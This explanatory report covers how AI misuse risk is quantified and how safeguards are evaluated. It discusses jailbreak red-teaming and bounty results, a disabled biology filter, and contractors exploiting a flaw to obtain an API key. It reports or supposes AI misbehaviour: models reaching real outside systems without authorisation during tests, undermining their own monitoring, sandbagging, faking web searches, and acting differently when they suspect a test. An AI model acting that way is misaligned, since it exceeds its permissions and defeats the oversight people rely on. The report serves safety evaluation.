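Collecting estimates from experts is slow. For the ransomware model, each expert had to give 50 estimates in each round, and nine of the 43 specialists the team approached agreed to take part. For the other eight models, the team instead prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and one human specialist looked over the results for implausible values.

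The nine people disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the cost of an attack, than about probabilities. Their estimates of quantities also spread further apart as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of gangs has no upper limit. But the model multiplies quantities directly into the total, so disagreement about them affects the total most. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they ignored it, and another gave the same answer for every level of capability.

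It is harder to establish whether the experts are well calibrated, meaning that events they rate at 70% happen about 70% of the time. The cyber paper had no outcomes to check the estimates against, so it tested whether experts gave wider ranges when they were further from the group's average, as they should if they recognised that they might be wrong. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38, so some evidently adjusted for disagreement much more than others. Even a high correlation would not have shown that the experts were well calibrated, since all nine could be wrong in the same way.

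SaferAI also ran a small test of its baseline reviewers. It altered three of twelve estimates, along with the reasons given for them, before sending the set to a specialist, who objected to all three. So a reviewer can catch clearly wrong numbers, at least where a historical record exists, but there is no such record for estimates about future AI.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues that language models could stand in for human experts and make elicitation cheap enough to use widely. SaferAI had estimates from both a human panel and an AI panel for only one of the nine risk models. The AI panel's probabilities were within 6% of the human panel's on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound, and the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was at times more than ten times the AI panel's. The AI panel's estimates also varied less than the human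 experts' did, which may only reflect that one language model played all five panelists. Eight of the nine risk models rely on AI panels, so their estimates of the total increase in risk may well be too low.

### What the published models found

The best AI of October 2025 raised the estimated harm above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and an AI able to do the hardest selected tasks on both benchmarks raised it further. At 2025 capabilities, the estimate rose most for amateur invoice fraud, because AI helps with writing personal emails and researching targets. The estimate fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The AI panel reasoned that the tools of the time would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But part of the fall comes from the method, because the panel gave narrower ranges than the baseline, and narrowing a range that stretches upwards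 lowers its average.

The main cause of the increases varied by scenario. In some, AI brought in more attackers, and in others it improved their odds of success or raised the damage they did. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause. The estimates also have wide ranges. For ransomware against smaller companies, the AI panel's estimate of the most likely number of gangs rose from 10 in the baseline to 12 with 2025 models and 18 with the more capable AI, but the range around 18 was 5 to 64. The cyber paper advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers and suggests using them for relative questions, such as which defences to strengthen first.

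*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) puts more effort into finding scenarios. Assessors work systematically through a system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and the parts of society it could affect, tracing routes forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. They then place each route in a broad band of likelihood, often spanning a factor of ten, and on a scale of severity from marginal to globally catastrophic. The bands imply less precision than a dollar figure and let assessors compare very different dangers. SaferAI objects that the search can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

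Mikel Rodriguez and colleagues' 2025 framework for evaluating AI's cyberattack capabilities uses cost instead of probability. As Murray and colleagues describe it in the methodology paper, the framework draws on more than 12,000 real incidents in which attackers used AI, and treats any step that takes at least 10% of an attack's total resources as a bottleneck. It measures how much AI cuts the cost of those steps. If a step takes 40% of the budget and AI halves its cost, the whole attack becomes 20% cheaper, whereas eliminating the cost of a step that takes 5% of the budget saves only 5%. Costs are often easier to observe than chances of success, but predicting expected harm still requires an estimate of how many more attacks would follow if attacks became cheaper.

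There have been too few biological attacks to build a baseline from past cases. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* collected direct estimates of the final outcome from 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. This increase of 1.2 percentage points amounts to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. Estimating the outcome directly avoids the errors of multiplying probabilities across many steps, but it gives a developer little idea of which step to block. Some of the increase may also reflect other changes the respondents expect in a world with such capable AI, rather than help from the model itself.

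### How far to trust the numbers

The most basic weakness of a risk model is what it leaves out. SaferAI's model is biased towards attacks that resemble past ones, because those have data, and it makes no allowance for routes that nobody thought of. It also barely accounts for how defenders might use AI, which would lower the true risk. Adding up its nine scenarios wouldn't give the total risk from cyberattacks, because each had to be narrow enough for experts to estimate.

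Dividing a risk model into finer steps makes it easier to match each step to a test, but doesn't necessarily improve the model. An expert who estimates a whole stage can consider every way an attacker might get through it, while a model with detailed steps covers only the ways its builders wrote down.

Dependence between the inputs is harder to notice and can matter just as much. In the invented example, suppose the analyst is unsure whether 100 or 500 criminals will use the model, and whether 1% or 5% of them will succeed. The averages are still 300 and 3%, and if the two inputs are unrelated, the expected number of successes is still nine. But more criminals may use the model if it works well. If the higher number of users always comes with the higher success rate, there will be either one success or 25, an average of 13, and expected harm rises from $90 million to $130 million.

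Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, report that most current models assume that their inputs are independent, and that this is rarely justified. They explain that modellers do this because the number of possible pairwise links grows quickly, from ten with five inputs to 45 with ten. In the discussion of a post titled *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, the modellers accepted the criticism but replied that experts would have to guess a number for every link, and that these guesses might do more harm than good. Assuming independence seems reasonable for a first version, but it probably makes the reported ranges too narrow.

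Rare disasters cause a similar problem. Experts gave ranges for the average loss, but much of the expected harm may come from a few enormous attacks. SaferAI acknowledges that its method probably understates the risk in such cases, and recommends modelling the extremes separately.

Defenders of the approach reply that a qualitative rating relies on the same guesses but leaves them unstated. The ransomware model supports this argument. Its figure of 700 affiliates comes from eight operators, while the same appendix puts the number of active operators at about 80. If the other 72 had only ten affiliates each, the number of gangs would roughly double, and so would the $102 million. A reader can find this discrepancy, argue about it and recalculate, which would be impossible if the risk were only rated "moderate".

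Risk modeling has a precedent in the nuclear industry. Before the Reactor Safety Study began, one adviser asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The study's report was heavily criticized, and the regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979. One post still credits the study with making safety claims open to audit, because reviewers could now challenge particular data and assumptions. A risk model also lets a developer connect its tests with its safeguards. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that once a developer has set the risk it will tolerate and measured what an AI model can do, the risk model determines how strong the safeguards must be.

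But reactor models improved partly because reactors kept running and engineers learned from what went wrong. The methodology paper checks its estimates mostly against other estimates, and acknowledges that two methods can agree and both be wrong. It proposes registering predictions before uplift studies report their results, and looking for effects large enough to appear in companies' attack data. For example, one of the risk models predicts that ransomware attacks per gang will rise substantially once AI can do all of BountyBench. Even such a rise would be hard to interpret, because AI and criminal tactics change at the same time. Jackson and colleagues add that reports of damage vary widely between sources, and that it is becoming harder to identify attacks carried out without AI, which are needed for the baseline.

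For now, the comparisons in risk models deserve more trust than the estimates of total harm. If one step remains the bottleneck under every plausible set of inputs, that is useful to know even when the total is uncertain by a factor of ten. But the models are not precise enough to support a release decision that depends on whether the harm is $60 million or $90 million.

### Why loss of control is harder to model

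In a loss-of-control scenario, an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and people fail to stop or correct it. SaferAI believes its method can extend to these scenarios because they also have an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. But so far it has tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks, and there are several reasons to expect that extending it to loss of control will be difficult.

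One difficulty in modelling the risk of losing control of AI is the lack of a baseline. Ransomware existed before language models, so an analyst can start from its record and estimate how AI changes it. Loss of control can't happen without AI, so every number has to come from judgement or artificial tests.

The formula's first two terms also behave differently when the actors are copies of one model. In the invented example, 1,000 criminals with a 20% chance of attempting an attack produce about 200 attempts in a typical year, because they decide independently. Now suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of one model and thinks there is a 20% chance that this model would try to evade its controls if it could. The expected number of attempts is again 200, but because the copies share the same training, probably either almost none or almost all of them would try. The actual number would rarely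 be close to 200, and controls that can handle 200 attempts might fail against 1,000 at once.

Test scores are also a weaker guide to loss of control than to criminal misuse. A criminal supplies the intention and needs only the model's ability, whereas loss of control also depends on the model's own tendencies, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. If models deliberately underperform, or testers fail to draw out their abilities, every estimate based on the scores will be too low. According to the methodology paper, the probability of this happening would probably outweigh every other input in a risk model that included it.

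Finally, the steps may form a loop. A model with access to its developer's systems could weaken the monitoring meant to catch it, which would make the next attempt easier. SaferAI combines its estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which factors influence which, but standard Bayesian networks cannot represent loops. A developer can still draw the tree without numbers to find the steps that every route to the harm shares and check whether anything would detect a model taking them.

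## Testing whether safeguards hold

Without safeguards, the hypothetical model in the worked example would add $70 million a year in harm. A developer would not normally release it that way, so the decision depends on how much of that harm its safeguards would prevent.

Suppose the safeguards work against 90% of the 1,000 criminals, who then attempt attacks, and succeed, no more often than they would have without the model. The other 100 get its full benefit. If those 100 are typical of the group, the added harm falls to $7 million a year. If the safeguards work against only 50%, it is $35 million. Developers cannot learn from capability tests which figure is closer to the truth.

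The percentage is a share of people, not requests, and is easy to misread. If a filter blocks nine in ten harmful requests and each try is independent, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer. The people who get through may also be unusual. Suppose they are the 100 most determined criminals, who would all attempt an attack with or without the model. The model raises their successful attacks from one to three a year, which adds $20 million in harm even though the safeguards hold for 90% of the whole group.

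### The layers between a model and an attacker

Developers usually combine several safeguards, starting with the model. In refusal training, the developer rewards the model for declining dangerous requests. The Frontier Model Forum notes in its report on mitigations that this training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying ability in place, which is why jailbreaks are possible.

Filters check what goes into the model and what comes out. The simplest is another language model instructed to judge whether a text is harmful. It is easy to set up, but running it on every message takes a lot of computing power. A classifier trained for the purpose takes less and can cut off an answer while the model is still writing it. A probe, a small program that detects warning signs in the model's internal calculations, takes less still, but developers generally have to retrain probes for each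 new version of the model. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported* (Ortutay, 2026) describes how Anthropic's systems stopped a request for help writing a grant application. The proposed research was on making the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Scientists write grant applications all the time, so a filter has to assess the subject of a request as well as its form.

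Account checks make repeat attempts at misuse harder. A developer can verify users' identities, suspend or ban people who keep sending suspicious requests, and reserve some abilities for users it has vetted. Monitoring is slower but covers more context, because staff or software search records for patterns that no single message would reveal. However, it raises privacy concerns, and human review is hard to scale. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) presents cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026. Such a report can show that monitoring catches some people who misuse a model, but not what share of them it catches.

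Rapid repair is meant to keep the other layers working. The developer collects new jailbreaks, often by paying for them through a bug bounty, and retrains the model and its filters to resist them.

Filters, account checks and monitoring would not restrict someone who stole a model's weights, just as they don't restrict users of open weights. Securing the weights is therefore a safeguard too, but developers usually assess it separately. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) criticises Anthropic for still treating theft by nation states as out of scope in August 2026, when it was internally using a model more capable than its public ones.

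Multiplying the miss rates of two safeguards gives their combined miss rate only if their failures are unrelated. In that case, a filter that misses 10% of dangerous conversations and monitoring that misses 20% would together miss only 2%. But their failures will often be related, because a request worded innocently enough to get past one classifier may get past the next for the same reason. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing layers of safeguards both separately, to locate a weakness, and together, because parts that work in isolation can fail in combination.

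### Saying what the safeguards must do

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, sets out five steps for checking safeguards against misuse. In the first, the developer states what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers it has in mind, and what assumptions it is making. For example, if a usage policy tells users not to carry out cyberattacks with the model, the requirement would be that the safeguards prevent them from doing so.

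Safeguards that stop an amateur may not stop a professional. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the case of a hypothetical developer whose attackers are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The model, with its safeguards, must add less than a set amount of expected harm. In the example, a limit of $10 million a year would require the safeguards to hold against at least 86% of the attackers.

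Next, the developer lists its safeguards, which the institute sorts into three groups. System safeguards, such as refusal training, stop someone with access from getting harmful output. Access safeguards, such as identity checks, keep attackers out. Maintenance safeguards, such as a bug bounty, keep the others effective over time.

### Paying people to break in

The third step is to gather evidence. A developer can run a filter on a stored collection of harmful requests, or have another AI system generate attacks automatically. Both are easy to repeat, but a stored collection contains only attacks that somebody has already thought of. Skilled people who adapt to what they find provide a harder test. The institute also wants outsiders to gather some of the evidence or review the developer's evidence.

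Clymer and colleagues measure how long it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts on the threat write requests that represent what an attacker would need to ask, and red-teamers try to get useful answers to as many as they can. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unguarded model would give). The result is a curve for each red-teamer, showing requests fulfilled against time spent.

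Some safeguards, such as account bans, would distort this measurement because red-teamers who kept getting banned would spend less time looking for weaknesses. The main test therefore leaves their accounts open and adds the time they would have lost to a ban. A separate team measures that time by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team cannot use.

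The hypothetical developer updates its defences every 24 hours, but a red-teamer with a working jailbreak could get through the whole set of requests before the next update. Experts judge that a real novice could use at most three answers a day, so the test also triggers an update after every three successful requests.

The results depend heavily on who attacks the safeguards and what they stand to gain. Employees who own shares in the company profit from a release, so they have a reason not to try their hardest. Clymer and colleagues suggest using contractors who have a record of breaking safeguards, own no shares, and earn a bonus for success, along with a public bounty that pays only for results. The red team should have at least as many resources and as much information as a real attacker. Apart from making routine repairs, the developer should not train its defences on the team's attacks,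 because the defences would then look stronger in the test than they would be against other attackers.

The best-known published results concern Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's purpose-trained filters. The Frontier Model Forum credits them with defending against universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on almost any request, through thousands of hours of human red-teaming. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) puts the total at more than 3,000 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that drew out answers as detailed as an unguarded model's to most of the test questions, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests. A revised version cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%, while refusing an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic and using about 24% more computing power. When Anthropic invited the public to attack its classifiers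 in February 2025, 339 people took part. Four passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, draws on two years of testing. According to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*, it found that safeguards were getting better, but that every system tested could still be bypassed in some way and that protection varied between companies. Thezvi reads Anthropic's August 2026 report as suggesting that the institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. If so, a test that relied on Anthropic's own red team would overstate the effort an attacker needs. Anthropic plans to make its internal red-teaming better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bounty programmes combined.

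### The cost of blocking too much

A developer can make almost any filter catch more dangerous conversations by making it stricter, but it will then also block more harmless ones. Suppose ten out of a million conversations about biology in a day are dangerous. A filter that catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest would stop nine dangerous conversations and about 5,000 harmless ones.

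This is one reason to respond gradually. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer blocks a suspicious request immediately but suspends the account only after repeated ones. If the requests continue, it warns the user and then bans the account. A person reviews the worst cases before the developer reports anyone to the authorities.

Wrongly blocked requests also push developers to loosen their filters. After releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what its biology classifier should block, with advice from experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that many fewer harmless requests trigger the new version. The company checked that the retrained classifier still generally blocked harmful content and research with both peaceful and dangerous uses. Such checks matter because red-team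 results from before a change describe a filter that the developer no longer runs.

### From hours of effort to residual risk

A developer cannot tell whether a model is safe enough just from knowing that a jailbreak takes 60 days to find. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* raises the questions of which safeguard measurements matter and what threshold should correspond to a given level of risk. Clymer and colleagues answer by treating a safeguard as something that increases the time an attacker needs.

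Their model starts with the chance p(t) that someone who spends time t on an attack will succeed. Attackers differ in how long they will persist, so the model averages this chance over all of them. Multiplying by the number of attempts a year, a, and the damage from each success, D, gives the yearly risk:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here f(t) describes the distribution of how long attackers persist. Most might give up within weeks, while a few might carry on for a year. The developer calculates R for a world without the model and for a world with the safeguarded model. The difference is the risk the model adds.

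The red-team results enter through p(t). If an attacker makes Q useful requests a day, r requests take r/Q days with the unguarded model. With safeguards, the same requests also cost the time needed to evade them, E(r). The attacker reaches the same chance of success, only later:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

For example, suppose a novice makes one useful request a day and would have a 3% chance of success after 30 days with the unguarded model. If the red team needed two days of work to get each answer from the guarded model, 30 answers would take the novice an extra 60 days, so the novice would reach a 3% chance only after 90 days. A novice who gave up after 30 days would have ten answers, and the same chance of success as after ten days with the unguarded model.

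The developer must then ask experts what share of attackers would persist for 90 days. If one in ten would, and the rest get too little from the model to matter, the safeguards return about 90% of attackers to their baseline. That gives the $7 million in the worked example. If one in four would persist, the figure is $17.5 million. The red team measured the 60 days, but the share of attackers who would tolerate them is a judgement, and the result in this example depends just as much on that share.

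Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and concede that some are false, but argue that a developer can set all of them cautiously. One assumption is that the number of attempts stays the same whether or not the AI model is available. In the worked example, three of the seven extra successes a year depend on additional attempts, so an estimate that held attempts constant would miss $30 million of the $70 million. A developer could compensate by entering a higher number of attempts, but only if it noticed the problem.

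The formula also assumes that attackers keep making the same requests in the same order and only take longer. But someone who finds the safeguards too troublesome can go back to using the internet, which returns their chance of success to the baseline. The formula could put that chance below the baseline and so overstate how much harm the safeguards prevent.

### When a jailbreak spreads

The model also treats attempts as independent, an assumption that fails when one person finds a universal jailbreak and posts it online. The effort needed to bypass the safeguards can then drop to almost nothing for everyone. This is why the institute's fourth step is to plan regular reassessments.

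The hypothetical developer keeps its red team working after release and lets it search for and buy jailbreaks as an attacker would. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues checked whether a month is fast enough by simulating a sudden and complete collapse of the safeguards. With the example settings, the risk took three months to cross the limit because attackers were at different stages of long projects and needed time to benefit from the collapse.

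That result holds only for slow threats. A novice working towards a biological weapon may need months of help, but a criminal who wants a single piece of malicious code may need only an afternoon, so a repair the following week would come too late. Clymer and colleagues leave fast threats as an open problem. A developer facing them has to rely much more on how strong the safeguards are at release, or on narrower access.

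The developer plans the reassessment before taking the fifth step, which is to decide whether the evidence and the plan are together sufficient. The institute puts the steps in this order because safeguards that hold on release day may not hold a few months later. It recommends showing the reasoning to outside reviewers and, where possible, publishing a version with sensitive details removed. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs and advise caution whenever a decision depends on its details. They also warn that a developer who chooses the most cautious value for every input may raise false alarms.

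### Eleven months without the filter

All of this evidence concerns safeguards that are switched on. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its blocking biological classifiers had not run for about eleven months on any traffic on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the fullest account.

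Anthropic first released models with these classifiers in May 2025. From then until April 2026, roughly 50,000 people used the platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic concedes that many vendors' screening could not have stopped even the less capable kind of attacker in its threat models. It also says that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for instance as a red-teamer.

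A software flag meant only for internal use caused the failure. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the conversations never reached any of the company's review systems. The layers that should have backed each other up failed together, and without logs the company could find the problem only by going back to the raw transcripts.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming exercises, and 62 from other use. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both peaceful and dangerous uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

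The review is reassuring about ordinary contractors, but less so about the attacker Anthropic described, who gets hired as a red-teamer. That attacker's conversations would look like red-teaming, and staff read only 30 of the about 378 flagged transcripts that looked like red-teaming. If one of the 378 had been a real attempt, a random sample of 30 would have had a 92% chance of missing it.

The same platforms had a second failure. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a password that lets software use a model directly. They used it for work outside their assignments. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without blocking by biological classifiers. Nobody took model weights or reached customer data. Anthropic deserves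 credit for containing the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned from the outsider and not from its own monitoring.

Neither failure required anyone to defeat a classifier. Thousands more hours of red-teaming would not have revealed them, because red-teamers attack the protected version of the model. Clymer and colleagues' example includes a claim that the safeguards will stay in place, but supports it partly on the grounds that outsiders seem unlikely to be able to remove them. Anthropic's own software had switched the safeguards off.

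Coverage therefore needs a separate test. A developer could list every route to the model, including those for staff, contractors and partners, send a harmless message that should trigger the filter through each one, and check that the filter blocks it and that a record appears in the logs. The estimate of residual risk should also include the result. If the safeguards in the worked example hold against 90% of the criminals who encounter them, but one criminal in ten has a route without them, they hold against only 81% overall. The added harm is then $13.3 million a year, almost twice the $7 million estimated from the red-team results alone.

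Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". It also says the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it does not know about.

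## What a clean test record can and cannot show

Much of the case for releasing a model rests on tests in which nothing went wrong. A developer might run 3,000 conversations in which a user asks for help with a crime, and find that the model refused every time. That rules out frequent failure. But a popular model handles thousands of times as many conversations in a day, so the developer also needs to know how high the failure rate could be despite the clean result.

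### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of uses, and each test is an independent draw from those uses. One test comes out clean with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually set the upper bound at the rate where a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean tests, is about 3/n. This result is known as the rule of three.

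The upper bound on the failure rate after 3,000 clean tests is 0.1%. If people use the model 10 million times a day, the record is compatible with up to 10,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, perhaps zero, but these tests can't show that. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 30 million clean tests. A 0.1% failure rate may be acceptable for rude answers, but not for working instructions for a weapon.

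The calculation also depends on assumptions that real tests often violate. If the 3,000 tests are 30 requests with 100 rewordings each, and the model treats all rewordings of a request alike, the developer has only 30 independent tests and the bound is about 10%. If the grader, often another AI model, misses half of all failures, the bound doubles. A developer that trains the model on the failures it found and then reruns the same tests can't count the second run as fresh evidence.

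The worst problems arise when the tests are not drawn from real use. Suppose a model is used 10 million times a day and every test is in English, but 5% of real use is in languages in which the model always fails. The model can pass every test and still fail 500,000 times a day. Deliberately difficult tests tend to overstate the failure rate, but nobody can convert their results into a rate for ordinary use without knowing how often such situations arise.

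*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) shows how much an incident rate depends on which transcripts are counted. In four incidents during cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought the model could have reached the internet, a rate of about one in 47,000. After discovering the fourth, it searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as severe, which makes the rate about one in 120 million. Neither is a failure rate for ordinary use. The incidents also weren't independent. All four occurred in tests built by the same partner, where a misconfiguration connected the model to the open internet although its instructions described a simulation.

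### Lessons from aircraft software

Aviation engineers faced the same statistical problem when aircraft began using computers for flight control. The usual target for civil aircraft is at most about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take 340 years.

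Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing could establish such rates. They also examined two shortcuts. The first, extrapolating from how reliability improves as engineers fix faults, would also require impractically long tests. The second was to have separate teams write versions of a program and let the versions vote. This helps enough only if the versions fail independently, and confirming that would take as much testing as the shortcut was meant to save.

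The same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that someone who starts with almost no opinion about a system and then watches it run for t hours without failure should give it roughly a 50% chance of surviving another t hours. An analyst who wants to claim a one-in-a-billion failure rate after a few thousand hours of testing must therefore have had very strong grounds for confidence before the tests began. Littlewood and Strigini examined the possible grounds, including experience with similar systems, good development practice and mathematical proof, and found none that could support so strong a claim.

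In the example, a developer who knew only that 3,000 tests were clean would have about an even chance of seeing no failure in the next 3,000 uses. At 10 million uses a day, the system would reach that number in 26 seconds.

Most of the confidence about very rare failures therefore has to come from evidence other than the test count. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic relies partly on its experience with earlier models to argue that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely. This evidence is reasonable, but it weakens the more each model differs from the last, and the report lists as a limitation that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

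### Extrapolating from near misses

Counting passes and failures discards information about how likely the model is to fail on each request. A model that refused a request once might refuse it 99 times in 100, or 999,999 times in a million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this difference in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast failures that have not yet appeared in testing. For each query, they estimate an elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They estimate it by sampling many answers to the same query or by calculating the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.

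The forecast uses only the ten test queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, because most of the danger comes from the extremes. It converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fits a straight line between that score and the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at least as high. Extending the line estimates the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of queries. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maximums.

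Suppose, as an invented example, that the worst query in 100 has a 1-in-10,000 chance of drawing out a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1-in-1,000 chance. The natural logarithms of these chances are −9.2 and −6.9, so if the line holds, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the logarithm's size by a quarter. Two more tenfold increases take it to −5.2 and then −3.9. The worst query in 100,000 would then have about a 2% chance, even though a test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would probably have produced no harmful answers.

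Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Some misses were much larger, and the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the queries instead of the worst ten, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a model seem safer than it is.

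Small chances also add up. If each of 10,000 queries has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%. Jones and colleagues found that the chance of at least one harmful answer could be high even when no single query was likely to produce one.

They then tested whether a system prompt, the standing instructions a business gives a model, would make the model choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no test prompt had made the bad answer more likely than not.

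Most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because that takes little compute. When the researchers sampled whole answers instead, they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would succeed more often than not. But they never extrapolated by more than a factor of about a thousand, and they drew test and deployment queries from the same source, whereas real attackers change their requests in response to what the model does. If a failure occurs only after one unusual trigger, the other queries might also show no trend to extrapolate.

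### Replaying real conversations

A developer that already has a model in use can make its tests of a new one much more like real use by building them from past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this. The team takes conversations with a previous model, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. A grading model then counts the bad replies to forecast how often they will occur after release. Once the model is released, the team checks the forecast by running the same grader on real traffic.

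Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 before looking at the production figures used to check the forecasts. Where a rate changed by at least 1.5-fold from the previous model, their replay method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's existing tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, were correct in seven. Most of the estimated rates were within a factor of two to five of the production rates.

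Assuming that nothing would change was surprisingly hard to improve on. Replay beat that assumption in only 11 of the 20 categories, and its overall score was no better. It did better in the 11 categories where rates had changed substantially, beating the assumption in eight of them, and those are the cases in which a developer most needs a warning.

The largest forecasting error involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The team traced most of its largest errors to differences between the test software and the live product. With a perfect copy of the live environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The environment is harder to copy for agents, which use tools to edit files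 and call outside services, so the team had another model simulate the tools' responses. Access to the original code, past tool responses and other aids made the simulation realistic enough that a model asked to pick out the real session did little better than chance.

Researchers outside the company can replay public conversations instead. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data.

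The rule of three also applies to replay. Williams and colleagues expected to detect a new misbehaviour if it occurred in at least about 0.003% of conversations, which is also the upper bound that 100,000 clean conversations would give. At 10 million uses a day, that rate would still allow about 300 failures daily. They note that a catastrophe occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million. They suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and correcting for this afterwards, but old conversations may contain nothing that would trigger a danger created by a new ability.

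### When a model recognises the test

Every method so far assumes that the model behaves in a test as it would in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test, can break that assumption. The AI Security Institute (AISI) examined a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

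In the worst case, a clean result would count only when the model did not suspect a test. Only 120 of the 3,000 clean tests would then count, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.1% to 2.5%, or 250,000 failures a day. This assumption is probably too pessimistic, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it would have otherwise.

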